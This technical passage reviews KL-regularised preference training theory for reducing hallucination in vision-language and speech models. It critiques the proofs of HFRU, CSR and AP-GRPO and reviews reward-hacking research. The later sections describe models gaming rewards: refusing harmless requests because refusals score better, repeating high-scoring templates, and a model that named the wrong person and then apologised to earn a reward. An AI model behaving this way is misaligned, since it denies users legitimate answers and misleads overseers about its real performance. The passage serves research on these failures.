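Zhao, Ji and colleagues also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with a KL penalty, whereas chi-squared penalties can remove it. The chi-squared result is of limited help because it applies to an objective that includes the penalty, which keeps both the learned policy and the optimum close to the reference policy. If the reference policy hallucinates, the optimum may do so too.

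### Several reference policies

Another way to improve coverage is to use more than one reference policy. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solve the objective exactly when the penalty is a weighted sum of KL divergences from several models. The optimum has the usual closed form, but a weighted geometric mean replaces the single reference policy:

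$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\propto\prod_{i}\pi_{\text{ref},i}(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i},$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one.

Suppose one reference policy gives "scooter" a probability of one in a million and "motorcycle" 99%. A second gives "scooter" 50% and "motorcycle" 49%, and both give a third word 1%. With equal weights, the combined policy gives "scooter" a probability of 0.1%. As in the earlier example of fine-tuning before DPO, this is enough for the optimal policy at β = 0.1 to give the correct word about 96% of the time. But if either reference policy gave "scooter" a probability of zero, the combined policy would too, so adding a reference policy can also reduce coverage.

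Aminian and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when *J* includes the penalty and to 1/√*n* when *J* is expected reward alone. They assume that coverage holds within a KL ball around the combined policy, and that the set of candidate reward functions is finite and includes the true one.

The constants in these bounds are too large for planning an experiment. With β = 0.1, a coverage constant of 10, rewards between 0 and 1 and only 1,100 candidate reward functions, the first bound requires about 70 million comparisons for a shortfall of 0.1 with 95% confidence, whereas Compagnoni and colleagues trained on about 70,000 pairs. The bounds describe the worst case, but they are still useful for showing which quantities matter.

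The same work also considers forward KL, the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference policy's responses. The reference policies then combine by an ordinary weighted average, so a response needs support from only one of them. In the example, "scooter" would start at 25%. Aminian and colleagues proved only the slower 1/√*n* rate for this penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) improves on this by using pessimistic reward estimates, reaching a shortfall of ε with about 1/ε samples under single-policy coverage.

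### Coverage from pre-training

All these theorems take the reference policy as given, although its coverage comes from earlier training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) studies how next-word prediction produces this coverage. It introduces a coverage profile that compares a pre-trained model with the distribution of its training data. In a graph-reasoning task, this profile predicted Pass@N, the chance that at least one of *N* sampled answers is correct, better than KL divergence did.

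An average such as KL divergence can hide the failures that matter most for later training. Suppose one model gives every good response half the probability it has in the data. A second model gives 95% of good responses the right probability and the other 5% a probability one million times too low. Averaged over the data, the KL divergence is about 0.69 nats for both models. The first model needs roughly twice as many samples to produce a good response, but the second will almost never produce the responses in that 5%.

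Developers could apply the same idea to images by sampling many descriptions of each image before training and checking how often at least one is faithful. If none of 100 samples for an image is faithful, GRPO with groups of eight will rarely have a faithful description to reinforce, even if the model's average score is high.

### What the theorems leave open for images

The guarantees concern whatever reward the labels reflect, so they apply to hallucination only if that reward measures faithfulness. Nguyen and colleagues rewarded a model only for avoiding invented objects, and it left out most of what was in the image. That model could satisfy every theorem in this section, because it may be close to optimal for its reward. More data would bring it closer to this unwanted behaviour. Pessimism does not solve the problem, because it allows for random errors in the labels but not for a judge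 that makes the same mistake every time.

The theorems also assume that the set of candidate policies or reward functions contains the right one. If a frozen image encoder gives a scooter and a motorcycle the same representation, the language model cannot name both correctly, whatever its weights, and the resulting error does not shrink as *n* grows. Most of the proofs also assume that training finds the exact optimum, which cannot be ensured by training briefly or by updating only a small set of added weights.

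For long captions, the coverage constant depends heavily on the comparison policy. A policy that always writes one particular 100-token description, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.6 per token, has a constant above 10²². The constant is much smaller for a policy that keeps only the reference policy's faithful responses, in their original proportions. If 65% of the reference policy's responses are faithful, the constant is 1/0.65, or about 1.5, regardless of their length.

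This gives a theoretical reason to prefer clean responses from the model itself over rewritten ones, as Yu and colleagues did in their second training round. The constant still grows with the number of claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the constant is 2.9 for 10 claims, 194 for 50 and about 38,000 for 100. A complete description of a crowded scene may therefore need far more data than a short caption, even when the model already gets most details right.

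The guarantees hold only for images from the same distribution as the training images. Good coverage of responses to COCO photographs would not extend them to charts or medical scans.

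## Guarantees stated for vision-language methods

The theorems in the previous section apply to KL-regularised training in general. Some papers also offer proofs about their own vision-language methods. The proofs for two of these methods, HFRU and CSR, need assumptions that their theorems omit, and both theorems have simple counterexamples. The theorem for AP-GRPO, a speech method, has explicit assumptions but concerns something other than hallucination.

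### HFRU: "animal" instead of "dog"

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a side effect of machine unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen concept. If training only penalises the word "dog", the model may start calling dogs rabbits. The paper's method, HFRU, therefore rewards the model for using a more general word, such as "animal".

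Training has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on its own captions of dogs after replacing "dog" with the name of another animal, which breaks the link between the image and the word. The second uses GRPO with five responses per prompt and a KL weight of β = 0.01. For an image of something the model should forget, the reward is

$$r(y)=-\lambda_1\,(\text{number of forgotten words in }y)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{1}[y\text{ contains a general word}].$$

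A program checks the response against a word list, in which "puppy" is a forgotten word and "pet" is a general one. A general word adds λ₂ = 0.5 to the reward, and each forgotten word subtracts λ₁ = 0.3 in the experiments on animal images. For images of things the model should remember, the reward is 1 if the response names them.

The idea could be useful beyond unlearning, because rewarding a general word for a doubtful object would need no judge.

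Lemma 1 states that adding the reward for general words to the penalty strictly lowers the hallucination rate, averaged over images of the forgotten concept, if the reference policy gives general words a non-zero probability. The hallucination rate is the probability that a response contains at least one hallucinated word. The lemma compares the exact optima of the KL-regularised objective with and without this reward.

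### The missing assumption in the proof

The proof uses the closed form of the optimum. The added reward multiplies the weight of every response containing a general word by $e^{\lambda_2/\beta}$, which increases the normaliser *Z*. According to the proof, hallucinated responses contain no general word "by construction", so their weights stay the same. Dividing by a larger *Z* then makes each of them less likely.

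But the lemma and its definitions allow a response to contain both a general word and a hallucinated one. For example, "an animal beside a bicycle" contains the general word "animal", and "bicycle" is hallucinated if the image has no bicycle.

Suppose that, at the optimum for the penalty alone, a share *a* of responses contains a general word. Let $h_1$ be the hallucination rate among these responses and $h_0$ the rate among the rest. With $m=e^{\lambda_2/\beta}$, the rate after adding the reward is

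$$\frac{m\,a\,h_1+(1-a)\,h_0}{m\,a+(1-a)}.$$

This is a weighted average of $h_1$ and $h_0$, and a larger $m$ moves it towards $h_1$. The added reward therefore lowers hallucination only if $h_1<h_0$, that is, if responses with a general word already contain hallucinations less often than the others. The proof assumes the extreme case, $h_1=0$.

In the following example, the photograph shows a dog on grass and no bicycle. The added reward multiplies the weight of "animal" responses by ten.

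| Response | Share with the penalty alone | Share with the added reward |
|---|---|---|
| "An animal on grass" | 20% | 43.5% |
| "An animal beside a bicycle" | 20% | 43.5% |
| "Grass" | 40% | 8.7% |
| "A bicycle" | 20% | 4.3% |
| Total with a hallucination | 40% | 47.8% |

The reference policy gives "animal" a non-zero probability, as the lemma requires, but hallucination still rises from 40% to about 48%. Half of the "animal" responses mention the bicycle, compared with a third of the others. The same could easily happen in practice, because a caption that mentions the animal may also be longer and contain more claims.

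With the published settings, λ₂/β is 50 and *m* is about 5 × 10²¹, so nearly every response at the optimum contains a general word, and the hallucination rate in the example would be 50%. One could estimate the effect of the reward before training by sampling captions from the reference policy, keeping those that contain "animal" but not "dog", and counting how many contain a hallucination.

The lemma would hold if the reward went only to responses with no hallucinated words, and if the reference policy gave some probability both to rewarded responses and to hallucinated ones. In the example, this would lower the rate to 14%. But the reward would then need a judge that can recognise hallucinations, which has all the problems described earlier and is less simple than a word list.

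### What HFRU's experiments measured

Jia and colleagues tested HFRU on two datasets. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the models had to forget dogs and elephants but remember giraffes, horses, guitars, houses and people. In a subset of VGGFace2, a collection of faces, they had to forget three public figures and remember seven.

| Hallucination rate | PACS, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Faces, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | PACS, Qwen3-VL-4B | Faces, Qwen3-VL-4B |
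|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 3.7% | 0% | 66.0% |
| First stage only | 29.0% | 86.7% | 16.0% | 66.7% |
| Second stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 58.3% |
| Both stages | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Both, without the general-word reward | 27.0% | 99.7% | | |

The last row shows the direct test of the added reward, which had a very large effect. Removing either of the other rewards hardly changed hallucination. Without the penalty, the share of PACS captions that avoided the forgotten words fell from 99.3% to 78.8%. Without the reward for remembered concepts, the share of correct names for the seven remembered people fell from 99.7% to 80.6%.

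However, most of the hallucination that the general-word reward removed from Qwen2.5-VL-3B probably came from HFRU's own first stage, which trains the model to call a dog a rabbit. The penalty does not reverse this, because "rabbit" is not a forgotten word. The lemma instead concerns hallucination caused by penalising the word "dog". Testing whether the penalty has this effect would require running the second stage alone, with and without the general-word reward.

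The first stage still helps. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was asked questions such as "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" about photographs of people it should have forgotten. It correctly avoided saying yes to 50% of these questions with the second stage alone, and to 96% with both stages.

The experiments also use a much narrower definition of hallucination than the lemma. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, classifies each PACS caption without seeing the image. A caption counts as a hallucination only if it confidently identifies the main subject as one specific animal other than the forgotten one, so an invented bicycle does not count. None of the four responses in the counterexample would count either, so the measured rate would be 0% both before and after adding the reward.

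The measure can also give a broken model a perfect score. One method that Jia and colleagues compared with HFRU damaged the model so badly that only 8% of its captions named the concepts it was meant to retain, yet its hallucination rate was 0%. HFRU did not cause this kind of damage. In every test, its models kept more than 94% of the concepts they were meant to retain, and their average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within a point of the original models'.

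For faces, the rewarded "general word" is "sorry", which signals abstention. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on faces with the second stage alone, the model learned to exploit this reward. In one response, it names the wrong person, retracts the answer, reconsiders and finally apologises. The response contains both a hallucination and the rewarded word, the combination that the proof rules out.

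To fix this, the researchers changed what the model said before reinforcement learning began. In the first stage, they replaced some of the target responses with a plain refusal to identify the person, and trained the language model as well as the vision encoder. After the second stage, the hallucination rate was 1%. This result is consistent with the corrected condition, since "sorry" now appeared mostly in responses that named nobody.

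### CSR: a self-reward checked against the image

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, let LLaVA-1.5 help to score its own responses. Since common word patterns can make an invented object probable, CSR combines the model's own probability for a sentence with a score from CLIP. For each sentence *s* and image *I*, the reward is

$$R(s)=\lambda\,R_I(s)+(1-\lambda)\,R_T(s),$$

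where $R_T$ is the product of the model's token probabilities and $R_I$ is 100 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the sentence, with negative values set to zero.

LLaVA writes a description one sentence at a time, generating several candidates for each sentence. CSR continues from the candidates with the highest and lowest rewards. The finished description with the highest total reward becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response. After training on about 13,000 images and prompts, the new model generates the next set of pairs and becomes the new reference policy. The main results use three rounds.

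The printed formula cannot be exactly what the researchers ran. A 20-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 0.6 gets an $R_T$ of about 0.00004, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.25 gives an $R_I$ of 25. The model's own probability would have practically no effect at any of the weights they tried. But their average rewards are around 0.5, so the code must scale the two scores differently from the formula.

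The experiments support combining the scores. Averaged over all the benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 66.6 before training, 68.5 with its own probabilities alone, 67.5 with the CLIP score alone and 72.4 with both. Its CHAIRs fell from 48.8% to 21.0%, while the average length of its descriptions fell only slightly, from 89 to 83. For the 13-billion-parameter model, CHAIRs fell from 48.3% to 28.0% and average length rose from 90 to 108. Length is an imperfect substitute for object recall, and a later section compares CSR with other models at equal recall.

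The result depends heavily on λ, the weight on the image score. CHAIRs for the smaller model was 40.8% at λ = 0.1, 28.2% at λ = 0.5 and 21.0% at λ = 0.9. Ordinary self-reward, a simpler method in which LLaVA chose the better of two of its own responses without CLIP, reached 24.0%. Adding an image score improved on this only at the highest of the three weights.

### What CSR's theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why the image score helps. In their mathematical model, the image, the prompt and the response are all vectors. The correct response is

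$$y_{\text{true}}=V_1^*x_v+V_2^*x_t+\text{noise},$$

where $x_v$ is the image and $x_t$ the prompt. The policy's responses follow a normal distribution around $V_1x_v+V_2x_t$, so $V_1$ and $V_2$ describe how it uses the image and the prompt. The theorem assumes that the correct response depends mainly on the image while the policy relies mainly on the prompt. It concludes that, for some positive weight on the image score, one round of training leaves a smaller error than training without the score.

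The proof takes the trained model to be one that always gives the response with the highest reward. That response is

$$V_1x_v+V_2x_t+c\,\tilde x_v,$$

where $\tilde x_v$ is the part of the image that CLIP captures and *c* grows with the weight on the image score. Training thus adds image information to the responses of a model that uses too little of it.

This helps only if CLIP captures the relevant information. Suppose the image vector has two independent entries. CLIP captures the first, which records whether there is a two-wheeled vehicle, but discards the second, which distinguishes a scooter from a motorcycle. If the correct answer depends on the second entry and the policy ignores the image, both of the theorem's conditions on the image and the prompt hold. But training adds only the first entry, which contains no information about the second, so the error is the same for every weight.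 The last step of the proof does not account for this case. The case matters in practice because the CLIP encoder in the reward matches LLaVA's own and so probably misses many of the same details.

The theorem's measure of error also differs from hallucination. For some quantity $z=b^{*\top}y_{\text{true}}$ that depends on the correct response, the error is

$$L(y)=\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(z-b^\top y)^2\big].$$

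It is the error that remains after the best linear prediction of *z* from the model's responses. If every response is the opposite of the correct one, then $b=-b^*$ predicts *z* perfectly, apart from any noise, which also cancels. A model that called every scooter a motorcycle and every motorcycle a scooter would therefore have the same error as one that was always right.

The theorem differs from the method in several other ways. It assumes infinite data, and its proof covers only a policy that ignores the image completely, relying on smoothness to extend the result to policies that use it slightly. The theorem also assumes that the trained policy, like the original, is a normal distribution with positive variance, which a model that always gives one response is not. In this continuous setting, such a model would have infinite KL divergence from the reference policy, so it cannot be the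 optimum of a KL-regularised objective.

The notation is also inconsistent. In the reward, λ = 1 means using only the image score, but in the theorem λ = 1 means not using that score. This is easy to correct, but even the corrected theorem would only show that some weight helps. The experiment with three values of λ is much better evidence for CSR than the theorem.

### AP-GRPO: conditions stated openly

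In *AP-GRPO*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train speech models to recover the intended words from recordings of people whose speech is affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease. A hallucination here is a word the recording does not support. Speech recognition software first identifies "anchors", the words that remain clear. AP-GRPO then rewards transcripts that keep the anchors and fill the gaps between them with words that match the sounds there.

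The method also requires the average anchor coverage, weighted by the recogniser's confidence, to be at least 0.95. Training gives anchors more weight when coverage is below this target and less when it is above. The main theorem limits how far coverage can fall below the target.

One of its assumptions is that some policy within a fixed KL limit of the reference policy meets the target. In the earlier examples, a policy that is faithful in 95% of its responses needs a KL divergence of at least 0.26 nats from a reference policy that is faithful in 65%, and about 12.9 nats from one that is faithful once in a million responses. With a limit of 1 nat, a suitable policy exists only in the first case. HFRU's lemma requires only a non-zero probability, which both reference policies have.

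A second assumption is that every GRPO step comes close to the best policy available at that point. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model's trainable weights slightly in 20 random directions and checking whether the training objective improved. Testing this assumption is unusual, but the test is weak because, with millions of trainable weights, 20 random directions could easily miss a large improvement.

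The bound is loose. Its main term is proportional to $(1+c)/(\mu^*\sqrt{T})$, where *T* is the number of training steps, *c* is a setting that speeds up changes in the anchor weight, and μ* is the ideal anchor weight. With the experiments' *c* = 2, and with μ* = 1 and *T* = 200, this term is 0.21. Even without the hidden constant and the error from imperfect training, the theorem would guarantee coverage of only 0.74 instead of 0.95. The theorem also applies to an average of the policies produced during training, whereas the experiments tested the best single checkpoint.

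Anchor coverage does not measure hallucination. Before reinforcement learning, one model transcribed a recording of the word "bat" as "bat bay a at". If "bat" is the anchor, this transcript has perfect coverage despite containing three invented words.

On recordings of speakers with ALS, a disease that weakens the muscles used for speech, AP-GRPO reduced Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate from 0.75 to 0.29. Errors in content words fell from 77.9 to 26.1 per 100 words, although this count includes wrong and missing words as well as invented ones. But the word error rate hardly changed with the anchor reward alone, so the improvement depended on the reward for matching sounds. The theorem does not show that this reward makes transcripts more accurate.

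### Questions to ask about a guarantee

HFRU's lemma describes an exact optimum rather than a trained model, because it allows the response probabilities for each image to change freely. Most of the experiments trained only the vision encoder and kept the language model frozen. A model trained this way can say "animal" only if the encoder produces features that the language model already describes that way, and changing the features for dogs may also affect those for horses.

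HFRU's reference policy would normally be the model from the first stage, which already calls many dogs by the wrong name. CSR changes its reference policy after every round. In the theorem's mathematical model, each round would add the image term again, with no limit on the total change, so a guarantee for one round does not cover three rounds.

HFRU's lemma averages only over images of the forgotten concept, so it does not rule out an increase in hallucination in descriptions of everything else. Jia and colleagues also tested the models on PACS sketches, a style they had excluded from training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B avoided the forgotten words in 99.5% of its descriptions, but they reported no hallucination rate for the sketches.

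Under the definition of hallucination used in HFRU's test on PACS, a model that answered "an animal" to every photograph, including photographs of guitars and houses, would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Measuring object recall as well would show that the model is useless.

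## Testing whether a trained model has improved

Most trained models are hard to judge because they hallucinate much less but also lose some recall. All four public checkpoints that Lee examined follow this pattern. On 500 COCO images, RLAIF-V lowered the CHAIRi of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 14.4% to 3.4%, but also lowered its object recall from 80.5% to 68.4%. Lee therefore asked how much of each checkpoint's improvement the untrained model could match just by naming fewer objects.

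### Comparing models at equal recall

A model writes until it produces a special token that ends the text. Adding a constant *b* to that token's score at every step makes the model stop sooner but otherwise leaves its choice of words alone. Stopping sooner lowers both recall and hallucination, since invented objects tend to come late in a description. By varying *b*, Lee obtained a curve *S*(*R*), the untrained model's hallucination rate when its recall is *R*. If a trained model has hallucination rate *H* and recall *R*, and the untrained model normally has rate $H_0$, the improvement splits into two parts:

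$$H_0-H=\underbrace{H_0-S(R)}_{\text{early stopping}}+\underbrace{S(R)-H}_{\text{left at equal recall}}.$$

At the same recall as RLAIF-V, the untrained model has a CHAIRi of about 7.7%. Early stopping therefore accounts for 6.7 points (61%) of the 11-point drop in CHAIRi, leaving 4.3 points.

The whole curve takes only one run of the untrained model, provided that it always picks the most likely token. At each step *t*, Lee recorded the log-probability of the end token, $\ell_t$, and that of the best alternative, $m_t$. With a positive *b*, the model stops at the first step where

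$$\ell_t+b\ge m_t.$$

The model would have chosen the same words up to that step, so the recorded probabilities still apply. Cutting the original description there therefore gives exactly what a new run would produce. Suppose the end token trails the best alternative by 5.5 nats after the first sentence, 3.5 after the second and 0.5 after the third. The model then stops after three sentences at *b* = 1, after two at *b* = 4 and after one at *b* = 6.

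Lee chose *b* on one half of the images and compared the models on the other half, to avoid fitting *b* to chance features of the test images, and repeated this over five random splits. The table shows results on two separate sets of 500 COCO images. The CHAIRi and recall figures are for the first set.

| | CHAIRi | Object recall | Share matched by early stopping (first set) | Points left (first set) | Share matched by early stopping (second set) | Points left (second set) |
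|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | | | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 61% | 4.3 | 58% | 5.0 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77% | 2.4 | 61% | 4.6 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 86% | 1.3 | 74% | 2.5 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 164% | −1.5 | 74% | 1.1 |

For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, more than half of the improvement was available without training. The remaining improvement is distinguishable from zero in every case except CSR on the first set, where the 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 2.75. HA-DPO improved so little that the share available without training is almost meaningless.

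On AMBER, stopping the untrained model early matched only 20% of RLAIF-V's improvement, because RLAIF-V's recall fell by less than two points. Early stopping matched 64% of CHAIR-DPO's improvement and 103% of CSR's, so CSR was no better than the untrained model stopped early.

Comparing descriptions of equal length would have missed most of this, because matching length instead of recall reproduced at most 24% of any checkpoint's improvement. RLAIF-V's descriptions, for example, average 93 words and name 2.2 kinds of object, while the untrained model's average 90 words and name 3.2. The trained models evidently do not stop early themselves, and early stopping is only a simple alternative that training ought to beat.

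Even at equal recall, CHAIRi can overstate a model's improvement, because it falls when a description repeats real objects. At matched recall on the first set, CSR's descriptions contain 6.2 object mentions, of which 5.5% are invented, or 0.34 per description. The shortened descriptions contain 4.3, of which 6.8% are invented, or 0.29 per description. CSR's lower CHAIRi therefore appears to come from repetition. By the same calculation, CHAIR-DPO has 0.23 invented mentions per description, against 0.26 for the shortened descriptions. RLAIF-V, the only one of the three with a large reduction, has 0.19 against 0.35.

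The untrained model can also do better than it does by stopping early. When Lee asked it to describe AMBER's images "briefly", its CHAIR was 6.1%, compared with 7.0% on the stopping curve at the same recall. Its recall with this prompt was higher than any trained model's, so the result does not show how much better it could do at the trained models' recall.

### What happened to the missing objects

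Lee also made the trained models write longer descriptions by lowering the end token's score. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost recall on COCO before their descriptions began to hit the length limit. About 95% of the object mentions they added were repeats. For example, RLAIF-V ended one description with an added sentence about a bride and groom enjoying their cake, although the description had already named the people and the cake.

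The untrained model's description of the same image named nearly half of the objects that these three models missed. Lee used the untrained model's descriptions to restore missed objects. The method finds objects that only the untrained model named and keeps those to which that model gave a high enough probability. For each one, it adds a sentence such as "There is also a handbag in the image." to the end of the trained model's description. For CHAIR-DPO, the threshold was about 18%.

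With thresholds fixed on the first COCO set, recall on the second rose from 65–66% to 79–80%, close to the untrained model's 80.1%. But 55 to 59% of the added objects were not in the image. The share of distinct named objects absent from the image rose from 8.4% to 21.6% for RLAIF-V and from 7.6% to 25.0% for CHAIR-DPO, compared with 26.9% for the untrained model. Restoring about half of the lost recall worked better. At 72.3% recall, 12.1% of the objects RLAIF-V named were absent, compared with 17.5% for the untrained model when it was stopped early at the same recall. A practical version would still need to check each added object against the image.

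Lee also tested whether the trained models use the image to tell real objects from invented ones. Each model computed the log-probability of every word in the untrained model's descriptions. Relative to the untrained model, RLAIF-V lowered the log-probability of invented objects by 4.2 nats more than that of real ones. This gap shrank to 0.9 nats when the input was a different photograph, so most of it depended on having the right image. For CHAIR-DPO the gap was 0.5 nats with either photograph, and for CSR and HA-DPO it was slightly larger with the wrong one. The test therefore suggests better use of the image only for RLAIF-V, which also kept the most improvement of the four when they were compared at equal recall.

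RLAIF-V did worse on POPE, where its accuracy was 3.4 to 5.6 points below the untrained model's. Lee adjusted the untrained model's preference between yes and no to match how often each trained checkpoint answered yes. Its accuracy then came within 0.8 points of that checkpoint's in every case, so the differences on POPE mostly reflect how often a model answers yes.

These results cover one base model from 2023, one prompt and only objects that COCO or AMBER recognises, not attributes or relations.

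### Reward hacking when the task involves images

A model can raise its reward without perceiving images more accurately, for example by omitting objects. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for other ways this can happen by training models on deliberately flawed rewards. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and used a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family to judge the responses. In the main task, a model receives an image and a question and must answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

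A model can hack its reward in three ways. In decision hacking, it refuses harmless requests because a refusal is less likely to lose reward. In evidence hacking, it mentions things in the image to earn a bonus but doesn't use them in its answer. In reward-form hacking, it gives the same high-scoring template whatever the input.

Their simplest reward shows how the first kind arises. Refusing a risky request earns 3 and answering it costs 3, while for a harmless request answering earns 1.5 and refusing costs 1.5. If a model thinks a request is risky with probability *p*, refusing has the higher expected reward when

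$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\tfrac13.$$

For borderline requests, refusing earned a reward of 2 and answering earned only 0.5, so the model should refuse many requests that are probably harmless. With this reward, the judge classed 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking. The share was 48.1% when training and testing included borderline requests.

| Share of responses classed as hacking | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
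|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for refusing or answering | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With words from a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With words for visible objects as well | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models and a reward that also compared the response with a reference answer both reduced reward hacking. Size alone was not enough, because with the simplest reward the judge still scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses lower than those from before reinforcement learning. Adding the reference answer to the reward reduced this to 26.4%.

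Adding a bonus for words that match objects in the image made hacking slightly more common at every size. Each increase was only 7 to 11 responses out of 320, so the consistency across sizes is stronger evidence than any single comparison. On questions about charts, a different check lowered hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. This check used a vision-language model to judge whether the response was grounded in the image.

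Yao and colleagues plausibly conclude that visual rewards help only when the check is reliable, but they tried the two checks on different tasks. The same 235-billion-parameter model also judged grounding during training and evaluated the results, so some of the improvement on charts may come from learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

Yao and colleagues compared training algorithms in a stress test that gave +5 for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses. Hacking rates were 48 to 53% with GRPO and 67 to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, the rate fell from 67% in the smallest model to 46% at 8 billion parameters. The best possible policy under this reward is to repeat the refusal, so an algorithm that hacks less is optimising less effectively. GRPO, which they recommend when a reward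 may be unreliable, was also the slowest of the three to raise the reward at 2 billion parameters, which would be a disadvantage with a good reward.

Yao and colleagues also argue that training creates new failures, because hacking was often more common among responses whose reward had risen than among all responses. These failures may not be new, since the measure does not account for whether the model's earlier response to the same request was also a hack. The direct comparison of responses is better evidence. With the simplest reward, the smallest model's average score from the judge fell by 0.98 points out of 10 during reinforcement learning.

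All of these runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.04, which was far too weak for the stress test. Even if the reference policy gave the refusal sentence a probability of one in a million, always writing it would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence and so a penalty of 0.55, against a reward gain of about 6. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact numbers.) Yao and colleagues did not vary β, so their results do not show what a stronger penalty would have achieved.

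### How far a KL penalty limits reward hacking

The classic measurements are from text-only models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against the smaller ones. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under PPO followed

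$$R(d)=d\,(a-c\log d),$$

where the constants *a* and *c* depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at $d=e^{a/c-1}$. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, for example, the peak is at 7.4 nats, and beyond about 55 nats the policy is worse than before training.

A KL penalty did not improve this curve, because the true score at any given KL divergence was the same with and without it. The penalty only made training settle earlier. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to early stopping and warn that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. It is not universal, since the image generator in *Flow-GRPO*, described earlier, benefited from the penalty in a way that early stopping could not have matched. Where the result does hold, the penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak but cannot steer it towards better responses before then.

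DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-style training when GPT-4's preferences are used as the true score. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

KL divergence is also a crude measure of how much behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy substantially while adding little KL divergence. Leaving out doubtful objects is such a change. This is why the errors-only reward that Nguyen and colleagues tested could remove most of InstructBLIP's object recall despite a KL penalty.

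How much divergence is safe depends on the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true reward can rise by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, extra divergence brings no further guaranteed gain and may do harm. If *p* is 1%, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the useful limit only from 5.3 to 7.6 nats, and the largest possible gain by 20%.

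In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted dependence on *M* fitted well, although a logarithm without the square root sometimes fitted equally well. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed text model and did not train a policy. They also assumed that the rewards of different responses are independent, which is unrealistic for captions that share an invented object.

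*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection, proving that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size increases. In the following example, ordinary responses earn about 0 and much rarer ones mistakenly earn much more. The policy uses one of the rare responses just often enough to raise its average reward by 1.

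| Probability under the reference policy | Mistaken reward | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence | Rényi divergence (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 36 | 2.8% | 0.26 nats | 6.6 nats |
| 10⁻¹² | 144 | 0.7% | 0.15 nats | 17.7 nats |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 576 | 0.2% | 0.08 nats | 42.5 nats |

The same gain in measured reward requires less KL divergence when it comes from rarer responses. The measured reward can therefore grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and nearly all responses stay the same. This cannot happen if the errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true quality, in which case weakening the KL penalty leads to real improvement.

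Rewards with a fixed range also prevent this failure. If a reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a tiny divergence allows only a tiny gain. This limit applies to rewards such as 1 − CHAIRi and SARGO's. It does not prevent ordinary reward hacking, because at 2 nats it already equals 1, the reward's full range. Heavy tails are mainly a danger for learned reward models with unlimited scores, such as the one in LLaVA-RLHF.

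Kwa and colleagues tested two text reward models and found their scores consistent with a light-tailed distribution. A search for high-scoring nonsense found a sequence so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. But they note that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome.

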